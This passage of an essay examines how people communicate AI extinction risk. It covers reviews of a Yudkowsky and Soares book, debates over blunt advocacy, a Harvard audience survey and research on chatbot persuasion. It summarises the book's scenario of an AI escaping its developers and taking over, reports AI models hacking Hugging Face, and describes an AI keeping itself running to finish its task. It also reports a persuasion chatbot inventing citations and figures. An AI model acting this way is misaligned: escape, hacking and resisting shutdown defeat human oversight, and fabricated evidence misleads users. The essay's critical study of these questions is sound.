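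The authors are much less certain about the near future. Transformer's *Book Review*, by the newsletter's editor Shakeel Hashim, quotes a passage in which AI companies climb a ladder in the dark. Each rung brings five times as much money as the last, but the top rung explodes and kills everyone, and nobody knows which rung that is. The authors say they are "not sure at all" whether the next step is the fatal one. They are sure only that everyone will die if nobody stops climbing.

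Far more people will see the title than read that passage. Alexander mentions the view that a book is mainly an excuse for a media campaign, which leaves the public with about a paragraph of text. If so, the qualifications inside the book won't correct the impression its title gives.

### Parables, a scenario and a treaty

The book opens by arguing that superintelligence would be dangerous, and presents much of that argument through parables. In one, gods compete by designing species, and the god of early humans announces that he has nearly won. The others see no claws, armour or poison, and the redwood-god asks how such an animal could ever produce rocket fuel inside its body. The parable is aimed at people who can't see how thinking could defeat physical strength. It is weaker as evidence about AI, because readers already know that humans won.

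Another story is about Mink, a chatbot trained to keep users engaged. Once Mink is superintelligent, it might keep people in cages and make them chat. It might also prefer artificial chat partners, or strings of nonsense that trigger its sense of engagement more strongly than conversation does, and have no use for people. Yudkowsky and Soares argue that training can produce unintended preferences, just as evolution selected humans for having children but produced a species that uses contraception.

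The book's middle chapters follow Sable, an AI that escapes from its developers and spreads a disease that causes cancer. It gains computing power because people need its help to find cures, and once it no longer needs people, they die. The authors present this as one example of how a takeover could go. But people often find a detailed story more believable than a bare outline, even though every added detail makes it less probable, so Sable may frighten readers more than the argument alone warrants.

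Alexander complains that the plot depends on an invented technique that makes Sable dangerous almost overnight, and this is where he disagrees with Yudkowsky and Soares. Kraus finds the people in the story implausible, since Sable's makers do no real safety testing and nobody ever suspects an AI of its cyberattacks. OpenAI's disclosure that two of its models hacked Hugging Face in July 2026 gives him some support. The story begins with an AI that can solve the Riemann hypothesis, a famous problem in mathematics. An AI-assisted proof appeared in November 2026 and no takeover followed, although Yudkowsky and Soares never said that AI would become fatal at that level of ability.

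The book ends by calling for countries to sign a treaty to stop AI progress. Inspectors would monitor any cluster of more than eight of the best AI chips of 2024, whereas companies now train their leading models on tens of thousands. Publishing research into more efficient AI would be illegal. According to Astral Codex Ten's summary of the plan, the treaty's members would bomb a rogue state's data centre if necessary, even if that state threatened nuclear war. The book asks ordinary readers to do things such as talk to people they know, protest and vote.

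### The launch

MIRI organised the launch as a campaign. In *Consider preordering If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a supporter explained to effective altruists that advance orders help a book onto bestseller lists and that American orders count most. The supporter added that list compilers may penalise bulk orders of more than about 50 copies, but that orders of around ten were fine. Soares also asked for advance orders and explained why. The organisers were open with their supporters, but a shopper who sees "bestseller" on the cover can't tell how many buyers were already convinced.

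The book reached number seven on the *New York Times* nonfiction list. MIRI's *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies release day* (2025) lists a profile of Yudkowsky in the same newspaper and an appearance by Soares on the podcast of Steve Bannon, Trump's former strategist. Its endorsers ranged from Bannon to the actress Whoopi Goldberg. Reviews were polarised. In *If Anyone Builds It, Does Everybody Die?*, the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus notes that one physicist called it the most important book of the decade, while the *New York Times* likened it to Scientology. He puts the truth somewhere in between. The book was still finding new audiences when Huntington (2026) reviewed it for a family medicine journal, under the title *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*.

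MIRI says that interviews with the authors drew millions of views, and that several members of Congress said the book had influenced their thinking. It also says that it is too early to judge the book's effect and that the book cost far more than it earned. MIRI is reporting on its own campaign, and it does not name the members of Congress. The Hugging Face incident and a year of new models have since changed the debate, so isolating the book's effect would now be very hard.

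### Reviewers who were already worried

Buck Shlegeris, who runs an AI safety research group, objects to the way the authors move between two versions of their claim. In *I enjoyed most of IABIED* he says he has a good deal of sympathy for the version with "using techniques like today's" in it. To get from there to the bare title, he thinks, they need something like this:

1. If anyone built superintelligence with current techniques, in a world like today's, everyone would die.
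2. Superintelligence may arrive in a very different world, perhaps decades from now, after people have lived with powerful AI for years and researchers have had much more practice at controlling it.
3. None of those differences would change the outcome.
4. So if anyone builds it, everyone dies.

Shlegeris rejects step 3 and says the book contains almost nothing about it. He thinks the years before superintelligence will offer many chances to reduce the risk, and that most safety work should go into using them.

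The disagreement about step 3 is largely over how suddenly AI will become dangerous. Yudkowsky and Soares say humanity gets only one real attempt, because we can learn little about an AI that can kill everyone by studying one too weak to do so. Kraus reports that they compare this to a spacecraft, which engineers can test on Earth but not near Mars. If AI improves gradually, though, each generation is a fairly good test of the next. Clara Collier, in *More Was Possible*, argues that Yudkowsky and Soares's certainty depends on a sudden jump, which the book covers in two sentences of its introduction. Yudkowsky replied to an earlier version of her review that his argument doesn't need one. She wasn't persuaded, and it is hard to see how the "one attempt" claim could be near-certain without a sudden jump.

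Collier also questions how Yudkowsky and Soares use evidence. They argue that nobody can specify what AI systems want, because developers train these systems rather than write them by hand. But Yudkowsky had reached the same conclusion by 2006, when he assumed that programmers would write them by hand. Two independent arguments can support the same conclusion, so this doesn't refute it. It does suggest that his certainty didn't come from the facts about modern AI, though a reader new to the subject would think it did.

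Piper points out that the book barely defends its premise that nobody can build a superintelligence that answers questions brilliantly but has no long-term goals of its own. Many people who aren't worried imagine that companies will just build a much better ChatGPT. She thinks the book proves much less than it claims, but she still concludes that nobody should be building superintelligence. If a plane has a 50-50 chance of crashing, she writes, you ground it first and let the engineers investigate afterwards.

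Not every reviewer who rejects the book's certainty rejects its call to stop AI development. Hashim agrees that companies must at some point stop building more capable AI, though he finds the writing smug and the talk of bombing needlessly shocking. Collier thinks the proposed chip limits follow from very specific beliefs that few other researchers hold. Zvi Mowshowitz comes closest to the book's position. In his *Book Review*, he would change the title only by adding "probably" before "dies".

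Shlegeris and Alexander both recommend the book to general readers even though they reject its confidence. Shlegeris says he knows of nothing half as good for explaining the basic case to the public. Collier thinks that isn't a good enough reason to recommend it, because different accounts of the danger lead to different policies, and even a good introduction may lead readers to support the wrong policy if its account is wrong.

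### Soares's case for courage

About two and a half months before publication, Soares (2025), in *A case for courage, when speaking of AI danger*, told other people who worried about AI that they were being cowardly. His argument goes roughly like this:

1. Listeners judge how seriously to take a claim partly by how the speaker seems to feel about it.
2. Many people who fear extinction sound ashamed of it, or talk about a smaller danger that they think will go down better.
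3. Listeners therefore conclude that the fear is embarrassing, or never hear about it.
4. The fear isn't a fringe one, since Nobel laureates, heads of AI companies and leading researchers share it.
5. So people who hold it should state it plainly and without embarrassment.

He describes a dinner where he had urged the other guests to speak their minds to an elected official. The boldest of them suggested that AI might help Iranians build nuclear material. The official replied that he had bigger worries, such as superintelligence wiping everyone out, perhaps starting within three years.

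Soares wants people to state their beliefs frankly, but he does not object to politeness. He approves of telling a senator "you don't have to agree with me" before stating an alarming belief, but objects when people who think the danger is large say that it deserves attention "even if you think the chance is very small". One commenter noted that most people have heard so many arguments of that kind that they have learned to ignore them.

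He also thinks that mild requests arouse suspicion. His example is SB 1047, a California bill that Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed in 2024. Soares says it would have more or less required AI companies to file annual safety reports. He had advised its drafters to be explicit about extinction. He argues that people who really expected everyone to die would ask for more than an annual report, so politicians assumed the bill was about something else, such as protecting large companies from competition. One of the drafters drew the opposite lesson, that a slightly weaker bill might have passed. Soares admits that the veto is consistent with both explanations.

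His main new evidence was the advance praise for the book. Of seven national security professionals he and Yudkowsky approached, five praised it strongly, one gave a qualified statement and one had no time. That is a striking result from people with reputations to protect. But he reports that cold emails to celebrities mostly got no answer, and that most elected officials and people who work in AI declined to comment.

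An endorsement also doesn't show that the endorser accepts the title. The authors' website for *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* quotes Ben Bernanke, the former chairman of the Federal Reserve, who praises an account of the risks that highly advanced AI "could pose". He endorsed the book despite its bluntness, but his claim is considerably milder than the book's. Jon Wolfsthal, a former national security adviser in the White House, goes much further and says that superhuman AI "would almost certainly" annihilate humanity.

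### The strongest view is not always one's own

The replies to Soares's essay mostly accept that people should say what they believe. The first reply supports him on that point but rejects the title of his book. Its writer believes that there is a real way for AI to cause extinction and that society should do more about it, and says that a person can state this view just as plainly. The writer adds that people should find the position they can state with courage. Soares agrees, and says he doesn't want anyone to pretend that something is obvious when they don't think so.

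Shlegeris warned against treating a claim as obvious when it isn't obvious to the listener. The listener may wonder whether the speaker thinks them stupid or is an ideologue, and may feel unable to ask why anyone would believe it. He tries to signal which claims are easier to accept, such as that AI will be a very big deal, and which are harder, such as that it might want to take our stuff. Speakers leave listeners free to disagree when they present a view as their own. Another commenter noticed that Soares's examples of courage mostly begin with "I", as in "I don't think humanity should be doing it", whereas his examples of cowardice include "we can all agree".

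The most substantial disagreement was about people in the middle. Soares thinks they get lost in debating whether the risk is 25% or 90%, and so sound unsure to outsiders even though they are quite confident that the race to superintelligence is reckless. A commenter whose estimate was near 25% replied that he couldn't honestly say the race "should stop" without saying how, because he could picture many ways a movement to stop AI would make things worse. He compared this to Iranian leftists calling for the end of the Shah's regime, who he said were right about the regime but did not want what replaced it.

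Shlegeris also doubted that courage explained the warmer reception in Washington, and thought the reason was that AI had become more capable. Soares replied that officials were already receptive in 2023, and that blunt briefings had helped. Neither had evidence that could separate the effect of blunt briefings from that of more capable AI. The campaign group ControlAI has had to decide in practice whether to soften its message for lawmakers.

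Overclaiming can also reduce trust, because listeners can check whether other experts agree with the speaker. If they find well-informed people who put the risk at 5%, they may discount everything the speaker said, including the well-supported parts. The speaker may then lose listeners who would have supported action even at a 5% risk.

Soares wrote that hardly anyone who had studied the issue thought the chance of disaster was really small. A commenter promptly named a well-known sceptic whose estimate was around 1%, and a reader who otherwise shared much of Soares's concern called the claim wrong and unnecessary. Soares correctly pointed out that he had written "most anyone", but by then people were discussing his sentence instead of the danger.

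The reviews show the same drawback on a larger scale, since people who agreed with half of the book spent pages discussing its confidence. But reviewers are unusually well-informed readers. A commenter who sided with Soares thought advocates could fail either by arguing boldly and losing or by being so careful that no argument takes place. Boldness raises the risk of losing but lowers the risk of being ignored, which the commenter considered the bigger problem in mid-2025. That view was reasonable then, but it is less convincing at the end of 2026, when most of the public has heard the warning.

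### Schneider's dilemma

Climate scientists had this argument decades earlier. In a 1989 magazine interview, the climatologist Stephen Schneider described a "double ethical bind." He said that scientists owed people the whole truth, with every doubt and caveat, but as human beings they also wanted to prevent a disaster. To do that they needed public support, and therefore media coverage, which rewarded frightening scenarios and few caveats. He said each scientist had to decide on the right balance between being effective and being honest, and added, "I hope that means being both."

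For years, opponents of climate policy quoted the passage, often without its last sentence, as a confession that climate scientists exaggerate. So even discussing the trade-off openly damaged trust. Schneider later recommended metaphors that convey both urgency and uncertainty. The ladder in the dark, which comes from two people not known for hedging, is a good example.

Yudkowsky and Soares don't face much of a dilemma, because their honest view is also the dramatic one. They pass the sincerity test, one of the report's four, but reviewers dispute whether the book is calibrated communication. The dilemma is worse for the larger group who put the risk at 10% or 25% and can see how well a simple slogan spreads.

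Some rationalists follow a rule that would settle the question for them. It forbids saying anything, true or false, that you expect to move people's beliefs away from the truth as you understand it, which makes it stricter than a rule against lying. Like the test of openness, it rules out hiding your main worry behind a more palatable one. It also rules out repeating the book's title while privately believing something much milder.

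### Saying "will" at 10%

Suppose a campaigner thinks there is a 10% chance that superintelligence would kill everyone, but tells a neighbour that it will. The neighbour's own estimate is 2%, and he trusts her judgement as much as his own, so he averages the two estimates. He hears "will" as 100% and ends up at 51%. If she had told him 10%, he would have ended up at 6%.

She might argue that people discount what campaigners tell them. A warier neighbour who gave her word a tenth as much weight would end up at about 12%, close to what she really thinks. But she can't know how much each person will discount, and her exaggeration does most harm to the people who trust her most.

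Besides getting the probability wrong, the first neighbour believes that she has seen evidence strong enough for near-certainty. He hasn't heard that, by her own estimate, there is a 90% chance that superintelligence doesn't kill everyone, or that some of those outcomes would include cures that a pause would delay. He will also undervalue partial measures. Safety research that halves the danger would sound hopeless to him, because he would think it still left a 50% chance of extinction, but it would sound quite good to someone who thought it left 5%.

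The case for a pause can hold even if the chance of AI killing everyone is only 10%. With 8.3 billion people alive, that chance amounts to 830 million expected deaths, so a ten-year pause that halved the risk would save 415 million lives in expectation. But about 60 million people die each year, and if AI would otherwise have prevented one in ten of those deaths, the pause would lead to 60 million deaths over the decade. On these assumptions, a pause would save about seven times as many lives as it would lose, and counting future generations would increase the margin.

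By the same calculation, the pause is worthwhile only if it reduces the risk by at least 0.7 percentage points. Someone whose P(doom) is 0.5% should therefore reject it on these assumptions, even if it would work perfectly. Someone at 10% should also reject it if it would stop only the careful companies and let the reckless ones catch up. Whether it would do that depends on how the pause is designed, not on how confident anyone is about extinction.

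The case for enforcement depends more on the probability of extinction than the case for a negotiated pause does. To someone who thinks extinction is 99% likely, bombing a data centre at the risk of nuclear war can look like the lesser danger, since some people would survive the war. At 10%, the bombing is much harder to justify. A campaigner who puts the risk at 10% can therefore argue for a negotiated pause without exaggerating, but she would have to exaggerate to argue for everything in the book's treaty.

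She could have said, "I think there's about a one in ten chance that this kills everyone, and no company should be allowed to take that chance." That meets Soares's standard of courage and is true to her beliefs. It also resembles the weaker thesis that Shlegeris would have endorsed, which is that nobody knows whether humanity will survive, and that developers should have to show that extinction is extremely unlikely.

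### Why nobody can score the forecast

A weather forecaster who says "70% chance of rain" on a hundred days can check those forecasts by seeing whether it rained on about 70 of them. Nobody can check a forecast of human extinction this way, because extinction can happen only once and nobody would be left to record it.

If someone built superintelligence with today's methods and everyone survived, a forecaster who had put the risk of extinction at 99% would look much worse than one who had put it at 10%. But the result would barely distinguish the 10% forecaster from one who had put the risk at 1%. The book's prediction may also never be tested. If developers first make a breakthrough in controlling AI, Yudkowsky and Soares can truthfully say that they never made a prediction about that case.

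People can at least check a speaker's smaller predictions. Collier recalls that Yudkowsky expected AI to go from the level of a village idiot to Einstein's in almost no time, but it has spent years in between. She adds that he was long sceptical of neural networks, which he has admitted was a mistake. But he also took powerful AI seriously two decades before most people did. His record is a reason to listen to him, but it doesn't justify 99% confidence.

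The public also hears from an unrepresentative set of people. Suppose that, of 100 researchers, ten put the risk at 95% and ninety put it at 10%. Their average estimate is 18.5%. The ten who are nearly certain have little reason to do anything but warn people, so nine of them speak in public. The other ninety have research to do and are less sure what to recommend, so only nine of them speak. The average estimate among the eighteen who speak is 52.5%, even though none of them exaggerated.

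Something like this seems to have happened with the book. When Alexander asked MIRI what it could offer a funder that other safety groups couldn't, it answered "moral clarity", and he describes himself as a boring moderate by comparison. Shlegeris calls it a "shocking oversight" that nobody had written such a book earlier. People who put the risk at 20% could have written one, but mostly didn't. The same selection happens on the other side, because someone certain AI is harmless makes a livelier guest than someone who thinks it probably is. Debates between people certain of disaster and people certain of safety leave out the views most informed people hold.

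### The Harvard survey

In *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*, Kestin and Soares (2026) surveyed people who attended a talk about the book at Harvard University on March 11, 2026. Soares spoke for about 13 minutes. Greg Kestin, a Harvard physicist, then questioned him and raised counterarguments for 35 minutes, and the audience asked questions for another 13.

Before and after the event, attendees estimated the probability that AI would cause human extinction or a similarly severe and permanent loss of human power, assuming companies could carry on largely unimpeded. They also rated their confidence in that estimate and said whether they agreed with the Center for AI Safety's 2023 statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority. About 180 people came, and 89 answered both times.

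| 89 matched attendees | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Median estimate of the risk | 50% | 70% |
| Mean estimate of the risk | 50.5% | 56.9% |
| Agreed that reducing the risk should be a global priority | 93% | 96% |
| Strongly agreed | 73% | 85% |
| Very or completely confident in their estimate | 17% | 28% |

The rise in the median makes the change look larger than it was. Attendees chose from seven ranges, and the median moved up by one range, from 40–60% to 60–80%. The average rose by only six points, and 61% of people gave the same answer both times. The increase in agreement from 93% to 96% amounts to about two people.

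Newcomers changed their estimates the most. Of the 15 attendees who had heard a little about the subject before, nine raised their estimate and none lowered it. Of the ten self-described experts, none raised it and two lowered it, which is too few people to show a trend. Newcomers also became much more confident in their estimates. Kestin and Soares take this as a sign of greater clarity, but an hour with a good speaker can make people more confident without making them more accurate.

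These people had chosen to attend a talk with an alarming title, and were very unusual to begin with. In a 2023 survey, AI researchers gave a median of 5% to a nearly identical question that did not assume unimpeded development. Half of the Harvard audience either left before the end or didn't complete both surveys. Those who completed both may have felt some pressure to give the answer that the event pointed to, although the survey was anonymous. The study had no control group and no later survey to check whether the changes lasted. Soares co-authored this study of his own talk, which the paper discloses.

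The survey is reasonable evidence that a live event can raise newcomers' estimates, at least for an evening. It can't settle the argument about blunt speech, because no second audience heard a speaker make the same case but put the risk at 20%.

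## Persuading people one at a time, in person and by chatbot

When friends ask Olle Häggström, a professor of mathematical statistics in Gothenburg, what he has been working on, he explains why a superintelligent AI might take control of the world, and they become kinder and kinder. In a post on LessWrong, a forum where many people worry about AI, he wrote that this annoys him. His friends don't think the danger is real, so they treat his state of mind as the problem.

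One reader replied that arguing for AI risk looks very much like evangelism from the outside. The speaker believes that everyone on Earth is in imminent danger from powerful forces nobody can see, and that the remedy is to convert people. Most listeners are polite to an evangelist without taking the message seriously, and become less polite if the evangelist persists. Häggström drew a similar comparison himself. If a religious friend asked him for advice because they feared a sibling would burn in hell for being in a same-sex relationship, he would find it very hard not to be condescending.

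### How far the comparison with evangelism holds

Urgency is the most obvious resemblance, but it is little evidence of whether the message is true, since an engineer who has found a crack in a dam is also in a hurry. But urgency gives any speaker, right or wrong, a reason to rush people into skipping checks they would otherwise make.

The reader also called the danger unseen and unfalsifiable, which is half right. Nobody has seen a superintelligence, but researchers can study its weaker predecessors, as they did in the shutdown tests. A listener can therefore check the early steps of the argument against evidence, but not the last one.

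The comparison is weakest on the duty to convert others. Evangelists believe that converting someone saves that person, but convincing a friend that AI may kill everyone makes the friend no safer. It helps only if the friend then votes differently, changes jobs or persuades others, and one more person doing so usually makes little difference. So there is rarely a good reason to press the argument on a friend who no longer wants to hear it. Häggström is tempted to keep raising the subject because he thinks it is too important to miss any chance of discussing it. He sometimes tells friends that they face the same danger he does, so they have as much reason to look for a solution. Another reader objected that this argument depends on the premise his friends reject.

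Evangelists don't usually say what evidence would change their minds, and people who warn about AI risk can also avoid being proved wrong, because their forecast may never be tested. In one forecasting project, sceptics and worried experts studied the question for dozens of hours and learned to summarise each other's arguments well. Most of their disagreement still didn't depend on anything they would find out by 2030. They expected the answer to one of their best test questions to narrow their disagreement by only about 5%. So people on either side can hold their view for years without being dogmatic, but an advocate should still be able to name a finding that would lower their estimate.

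*The Credibility of Apocalyptic Claims*, by a student of philosophy and religious studies, argues that predictions of AI apocalypse are less credible because they resemble religious prophecy, though its author is unsure how much less. That seems a reasonable starting point, since people have wrongly predicted the end of the world many times, and stories about it spread well whether or not they are true. But the resemblance only suggests why people might believe the claim without good evidence. It has no bearing on whether engineers can control the systems they build, so it should matter less to someone who has looked at the evidence on that.

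### Three guides to talking about AI risk

Advocates have written guides to these conversations. ControlAI's *Talking to friends and the public* recommends starting with something the listener already cares about, such as bridge safety or climate change, and working up from what AI can do today to what it might do later. The Center for AI Safety's *How to discuss AI Risks* recommends starting from shared values, since nobody wants technology that fails. It replaces "existential risk" with "human extinction" and "AI alignment" with "keeping AIs under human control". It also warns that people stop listening when someone treats them as a "potential convert". A third guide, by a LessWrong author who reports convincing many people in person, tells readers to assume that the listener is intelligent and to work out which facts they are missing.

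All three want the speaker to listen and to admit uncertainty. They differ on how to handle awkward questions. The LessWrong author says to answer the question the person asked, not a related one the speaker would rather discuss. ControlAI teaches a "bridging technique" that politicians also use in interviews, where viewers usually notice it. The speaker acknowledges the listener's point and then moves to the campaign's core messages.

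ControlAI also supplies quotations from famous people who are worried, but none from famous people who aren't. One is from Dario Amodei of Anthropic, who gave a 10 to 25% chance that something goes catastrophically wrong "on the scale of human civilisation". That includes disasters that most people would survive, so a speaker who presents his figure as an estimate of extinction is misquoting him.

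The LessWrong author's assumption that doubters are missing facts is partly true even of specialists. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025), a survey of AI experts, found that many had had limited exposure to arguments about AI safety. But the sceptics in the forecasting project had spent a median of 80 hours on the subject, compared with 31 for the worried group, and remained sceptical. An advocate who assumes that every doubter is uninformed will misunderstand such people.

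### An invented conversation

Suppose Ruth wants to talk about AI with her brother-in-law Colin, a lorry driver. She asks what he thinks of it, and he says he expects to lose his job to a self-driving lorry. So far she has followed all three guides without informing or steering him.

The Center for AI Safety suggests that worries about unemployment are often worries about losing control over one's life, which lead naturally to the subject of humanity losing control. But if Ruth tells Colin "It's the same problem, really," she is steering him with a false claim, since he could lose his job to a perfectly obedient machine. She could instead say that she worries about jobs too, but that something else about AI worries her more, and ask whether he wants to hear it. She would still start from his concern, but he could see where she changes the subject.

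Colin asks why a computer would want to kill anybody. Using the bridging technique, Ruth would say that she understands why the idea sounds odd, and that even the head of OpenAI has said the bad case is "lights out for all of us". The quotation is genuine, but it steers Colin with a famous name instead of giving him the reason he asked for. To inform him, she could say that the computer wouldn't need to want anyone dead, only to keep running so that it could finish its task. She should also say which parts of that explanation researchers have seen in tests and which they haven't.

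When he asks how likely this is, she tells him that she'd guess one in ten, and that other well-informed people guess far lower or far higher. She then asks whether he'd board a plane with a one in ten chance of crashing. The question conveys how large 10% is, but it also steers him a little, because a passenger gives up hardly anything by missing a flight, whereas stopping AI might delay a cure for someone he knows.

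Colin thinks the companies would shut down a dangerous AI long before it could end humanity. Ruth would do better to ask him what he thinks the companies would notice first than to tell him he is missing some facts, because his answer might expose a gap in his knowledge or in hers. If he says he'd rather watch the football, she should drop the subject.

### Does listening persuade anyone?

The political scientists David Broockman and Joshua Kalla ran the best-known experiments on persuasive conversation. They studied deep canvassing, in which canvassers talk patiently with voters, ask them to reflect on their own lives, and listen without judging. A 2016 study in *Science* and three later field experiments found that these conversations could reduce prejudice slightly but lastingly, and many campaigners concluded that listening changes minds.

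Broockman, Kalla and colleagues later tested that idea in *Listen for a change?*. Professional canvassers held video conversations of about ten minutes with 1,485 Americans about unauthorised immigration. The researchers randomly decided whether the canvasser told a persuasive story about an undocumented immigrant and, separately, whether they practised high-quality listening. The story reduced prejudice and changed people's views on policy for at least five weeks. Good listening made people think better of the canvasser and think harder about the conversation, but it didn't make the story more persuasive.

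That is a problem for guides that recommend listening as a way to convince people. Listening is still worthwhile, since Ruth can't answer Colin's question without hearing it. Storytelling doesn't transfer easily to AI either, because nobody has a story of living through an AI takeover. The nearest equivalent is the speaker's own story of becoming worried, which the Center for AI Safety recommends telling. It shows that the speaker is sincere but isn't evidence that the worry is correct.

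Vael Gates interviewed 97 AI researchers about the technology's future. In *Transcripts of interviews with AI researchers*, Gates compares the interviews to therapy and suspects that the relationship between two people affects how open they are, apart from the quality of the arguments. Five or six months later, 51% of the interviewees said the conversation had had a lasting effect on their beliefs, and 15% said they had done something new at work because of it. Those are high figures for one conversation, but most of the researchers Gates invited never replied, there was no comparison group, and people are poor judges of what changed their minds. The canvassing experiment is better evidence about listening, though it tested ten-minute conversations between strangers about immigration.

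### A chatbot built to convince people

*We’ve automated x-risk-pilling people*, by Mikhail Samin, announced a chatbot in October 2025 that argues that AI is likely to kill everyone. ("X-risk-pilling" is slang for convincing someone of existential risk.) Samin had practised persuading people, from Uber drivers to parliamentary staff, by looking for the facts each person lacked, and he wanted to automate this method. Visitors, some of whom came through advertisements, entered their age and profession and then typed a question or a counterargument. The chatbot adapted its explanations to these personal details, and its makers used them to learn which arguments worked on whom.

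After a reply, the site asked users to rate how helpful it had been, from 0 ("Not at all") to 10 ("Completely changed my mind"). The first 24 ratings had a median of 5 and an average of 4.46. The scale combined helpfulness with change of mind, so someone who found the answer useful but still disagreed might reasonably choose 5. One person who chose 0 explained that they had been convinced already. Samin acknowledged that people who bother to rate a reply may not be typical. AIGSI × AISGF's *Preventing AI from killing everyone*, the makers' fundraising page, nevertheless used the ratings to claim that users on average "moved nearly halfway" towards completely changing their minds, although nobody had measured what users believed before they started.

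A reader suggested a better test: ask people, before and after an attempt to persuade them, to list the three events most likely to cause human extinction within a century, and count how many add AI or move it up. The reader had tested articles and videos this way and found conversion rates of roughly 30% to 65%. Samin liked the idea.

Other readers objected to the chatbot's manner. One felt on their guard as soon as the site opened because its message seemed to be "I will convince you", and thought it should have asked visitors for their views. Another, who worked on a similar chatbot, found that Samin's argued skilfully but showed no interest in understanding the visitor. This reader said it is hard to make a language model curious because it tends either to agree with everything or to stick to its position. A third visitor argued that humanity was playing Russian roulette with five of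 the six chambers loaded, which was still a terrible idea, but the chatbot kept insisting that all six were loaded.

Samin replied that a site promising to care about visitors' opinions would mislead them, since its purpose was to tell them something they didn't know. In that respect, the chatbot is open with visitors. But curiosity matters even to a campaigner. In the Russian roulette exchange, the visitor already wanted to stop, yet the chatbot focused on the difference between 83% and 100%.

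The most damaging complaint was about accuracy. A critic called the chatbot a "lying propaganda bot" and posted a conversation in which it cited a paper for a 69% figure and a quotation that were not in the paper, and gave links that did not work. Samin answered that a notice on the site warned about invented links, that most conversations were about arguments and not surveys, and that the chatbot had told the same critic that most machine learning researchers do not expect doom. Even if all of that is true, a newcomer who sees a precise figure with a citation has no reason to doubt the figure.

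### Why AI persuades, and what happens to accuracy

Another reader asked Samin whether the method depended on being right, or whether someone could use it to spread fear of vaccines. He said it did, because the chatbot won people over with valid arguments. But he also said he was keeping its instructions private in case someone changed them to argue for something false, which undermines his first answer. *Large language models can effectively convince people to believe conspiracies* (2026) reports experiments in which chatbots argued for or against a conspiracy theory that the participant was unsure about. The chatbots that argued for the theory were effective at convincing people. Afterwards, the researchers told the deceived participants about the deception and had the chatbot correct every false claim.

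The largest study of the subject, *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, *Science*, 2025), explains why persuasion doesn't require truth. In it, 19 language models tried to persuade 76,977 British adults on 707 political issues. Participants rated their agreement with a statement on a 100-point scale before and after a conversation that lasted nine minutes on average. Conversation was 41% to 52% more persuasive than a 200-word message written by the same model.

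Tailoring arguments to the individual, which many people fear most, added less than half a point. Telling the model to provide facts and evidence helped more, moving people by 10.6 points, compared with 8.3 when it was simply told to be persuasive. Telling it to imitate deep canvassing did worse than the simple instruction. The best predictor of success was the number of checkable claims the model made, and each extra claim was associated with about 0.3 points more persuasion.

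Across all the conversations, 81% of the models' claims were accurate. But the instruction that made models most persuasive also made the best persuaders among them less accurate:

| Model | Accurate claims when told to use facts | Accurate claims under other instructions |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, March 2025 version | 62% | 78% |
| GPT-4.5, second study | 56% | 70% |
| GPT-4.5, third study | 72% | 82% |

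The errors seem to be a by-product. When the researchers told one model to invent information, it made more false claims but was no more persuasive. A model told to produce twenty-five facts in nine minutes apparently runs out of good ones. This suggests that the chatbot's invented 69% was not a fluke, and that a campaign that adjusts its chatbot for higher ratings should expect more inventions unless it checks for them.

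*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment in which AI was more persuasive than ordinary people, professional canvassers and 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions. AI lost its lead over coached debaters only when the researchers limited it to human typing speed and message length. Listeners could hardly tell when a speaker, human or machine, was making things up. The correlation between the share of a speaker's claims that were false and listeners' sense that the speaker had lied was only 0.05. The experiment therefore gives little support to an earlier claim, from the LessWrong author's guide, that truthful arguments "ring differently".

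Changing beliefs is also different from getting people to act. *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues, 2026) reports that when AI asked people to sign real petitions on subjects such as nuclear disarmament, signing rose by 19.7 percentage points in the larger experiment. The methods that changed opinions most were not the ones that produced the most signatures. Giving information about the issue was among the best methods for changing opinions but the worst of eight for getting signatures. Asking people to plan when and how they would act, or to agree to small commitments first, got more people to sign, mostly those who were already sympathetic. A campaign that wants signatures therefore has a reason to pressure people instead of informing them, and most of the people it pressures will be its own supporters.

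### Consent, distress and decisions

A friend who accepts a dinner invitation hasn't agreed to hear that everyone may die. The speaker can easily ask first, and loses little by asking, because hidden persuasion hardly works. *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla, 2026) describes a field experiment that gave 3,160 Americans a general-purpose chatbot. For some of them, the chatbot covertly argued against their view of universal basic income whenever the topic was relevant. Eight weeks of this would have shifted about 1 vote in 100 in a referendum, which was statistically indistinguishable from zero, compared with 21 in 100 for one openly persuasive conversation. The hidden version failed largely because basic income seldom came up, and 40% of the people targeted never saw it mentioned.

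However, full disclosure may make persuasion less effective. *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion* (2026) found that people who read a short warning before talking to a persuasive chatbot were harder to persuade. An honest campaigner should accept losing some people this way, since they are the ones who would have objected had they known.

Consent also covers how a conversation is used afterwards. To rebut his critic, Samin looked up the critic's exchanges with the chatbot and quoted them publicly. Gates's invitation described a survey of researchers' views on AI and did not mention AI safety. Researchers normally leave out such details to avoid biasing answers, but about half of the people who replied to the follow-up say the conversation lastingly changed their beliefs, which they had not agreed to.

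Distress is harder to avoid, because someone who understands that they may die has a reason to be upset. The Center for AI Safety warns that speakers who offer no source of hope leave people hopeless, and suggests telling them what governments are doing and that they can write to their representatives. This is good advice as long as the hope is real. A speaker who puts the risk at 90% can't honestly end cheerfully, and may only be able to stay a while and call the next day. A chatbot can't do that, and its records look the same whether a visitor closed the page in tears or out of boredom.

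People who come to believe that AI could end humanity may also act on that belief by leaving a degree, no longer saving for a pension or deciding against having children. Hackenburg and Wagner's team contacted their participants again five to ten months later and found that AI's effect on opinions had shrunk from 12.9 points to 1.9, while the human persuaders' effect had almost disappeared. Those conversations were about ordinary British politics, and fear of extinction may last longer. But if it fades in the same way, someone who drops out of university within a week of being persuaded may no longer hold the belief by the time they regret leaving. Even a lasting belief may not justify the decision. A person who sees a 10% chance that AI kills everyone before they retire will probably still need a pension. A persuader who cares about the listener should tell them this, even if it makes the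 danger sound less urgent.

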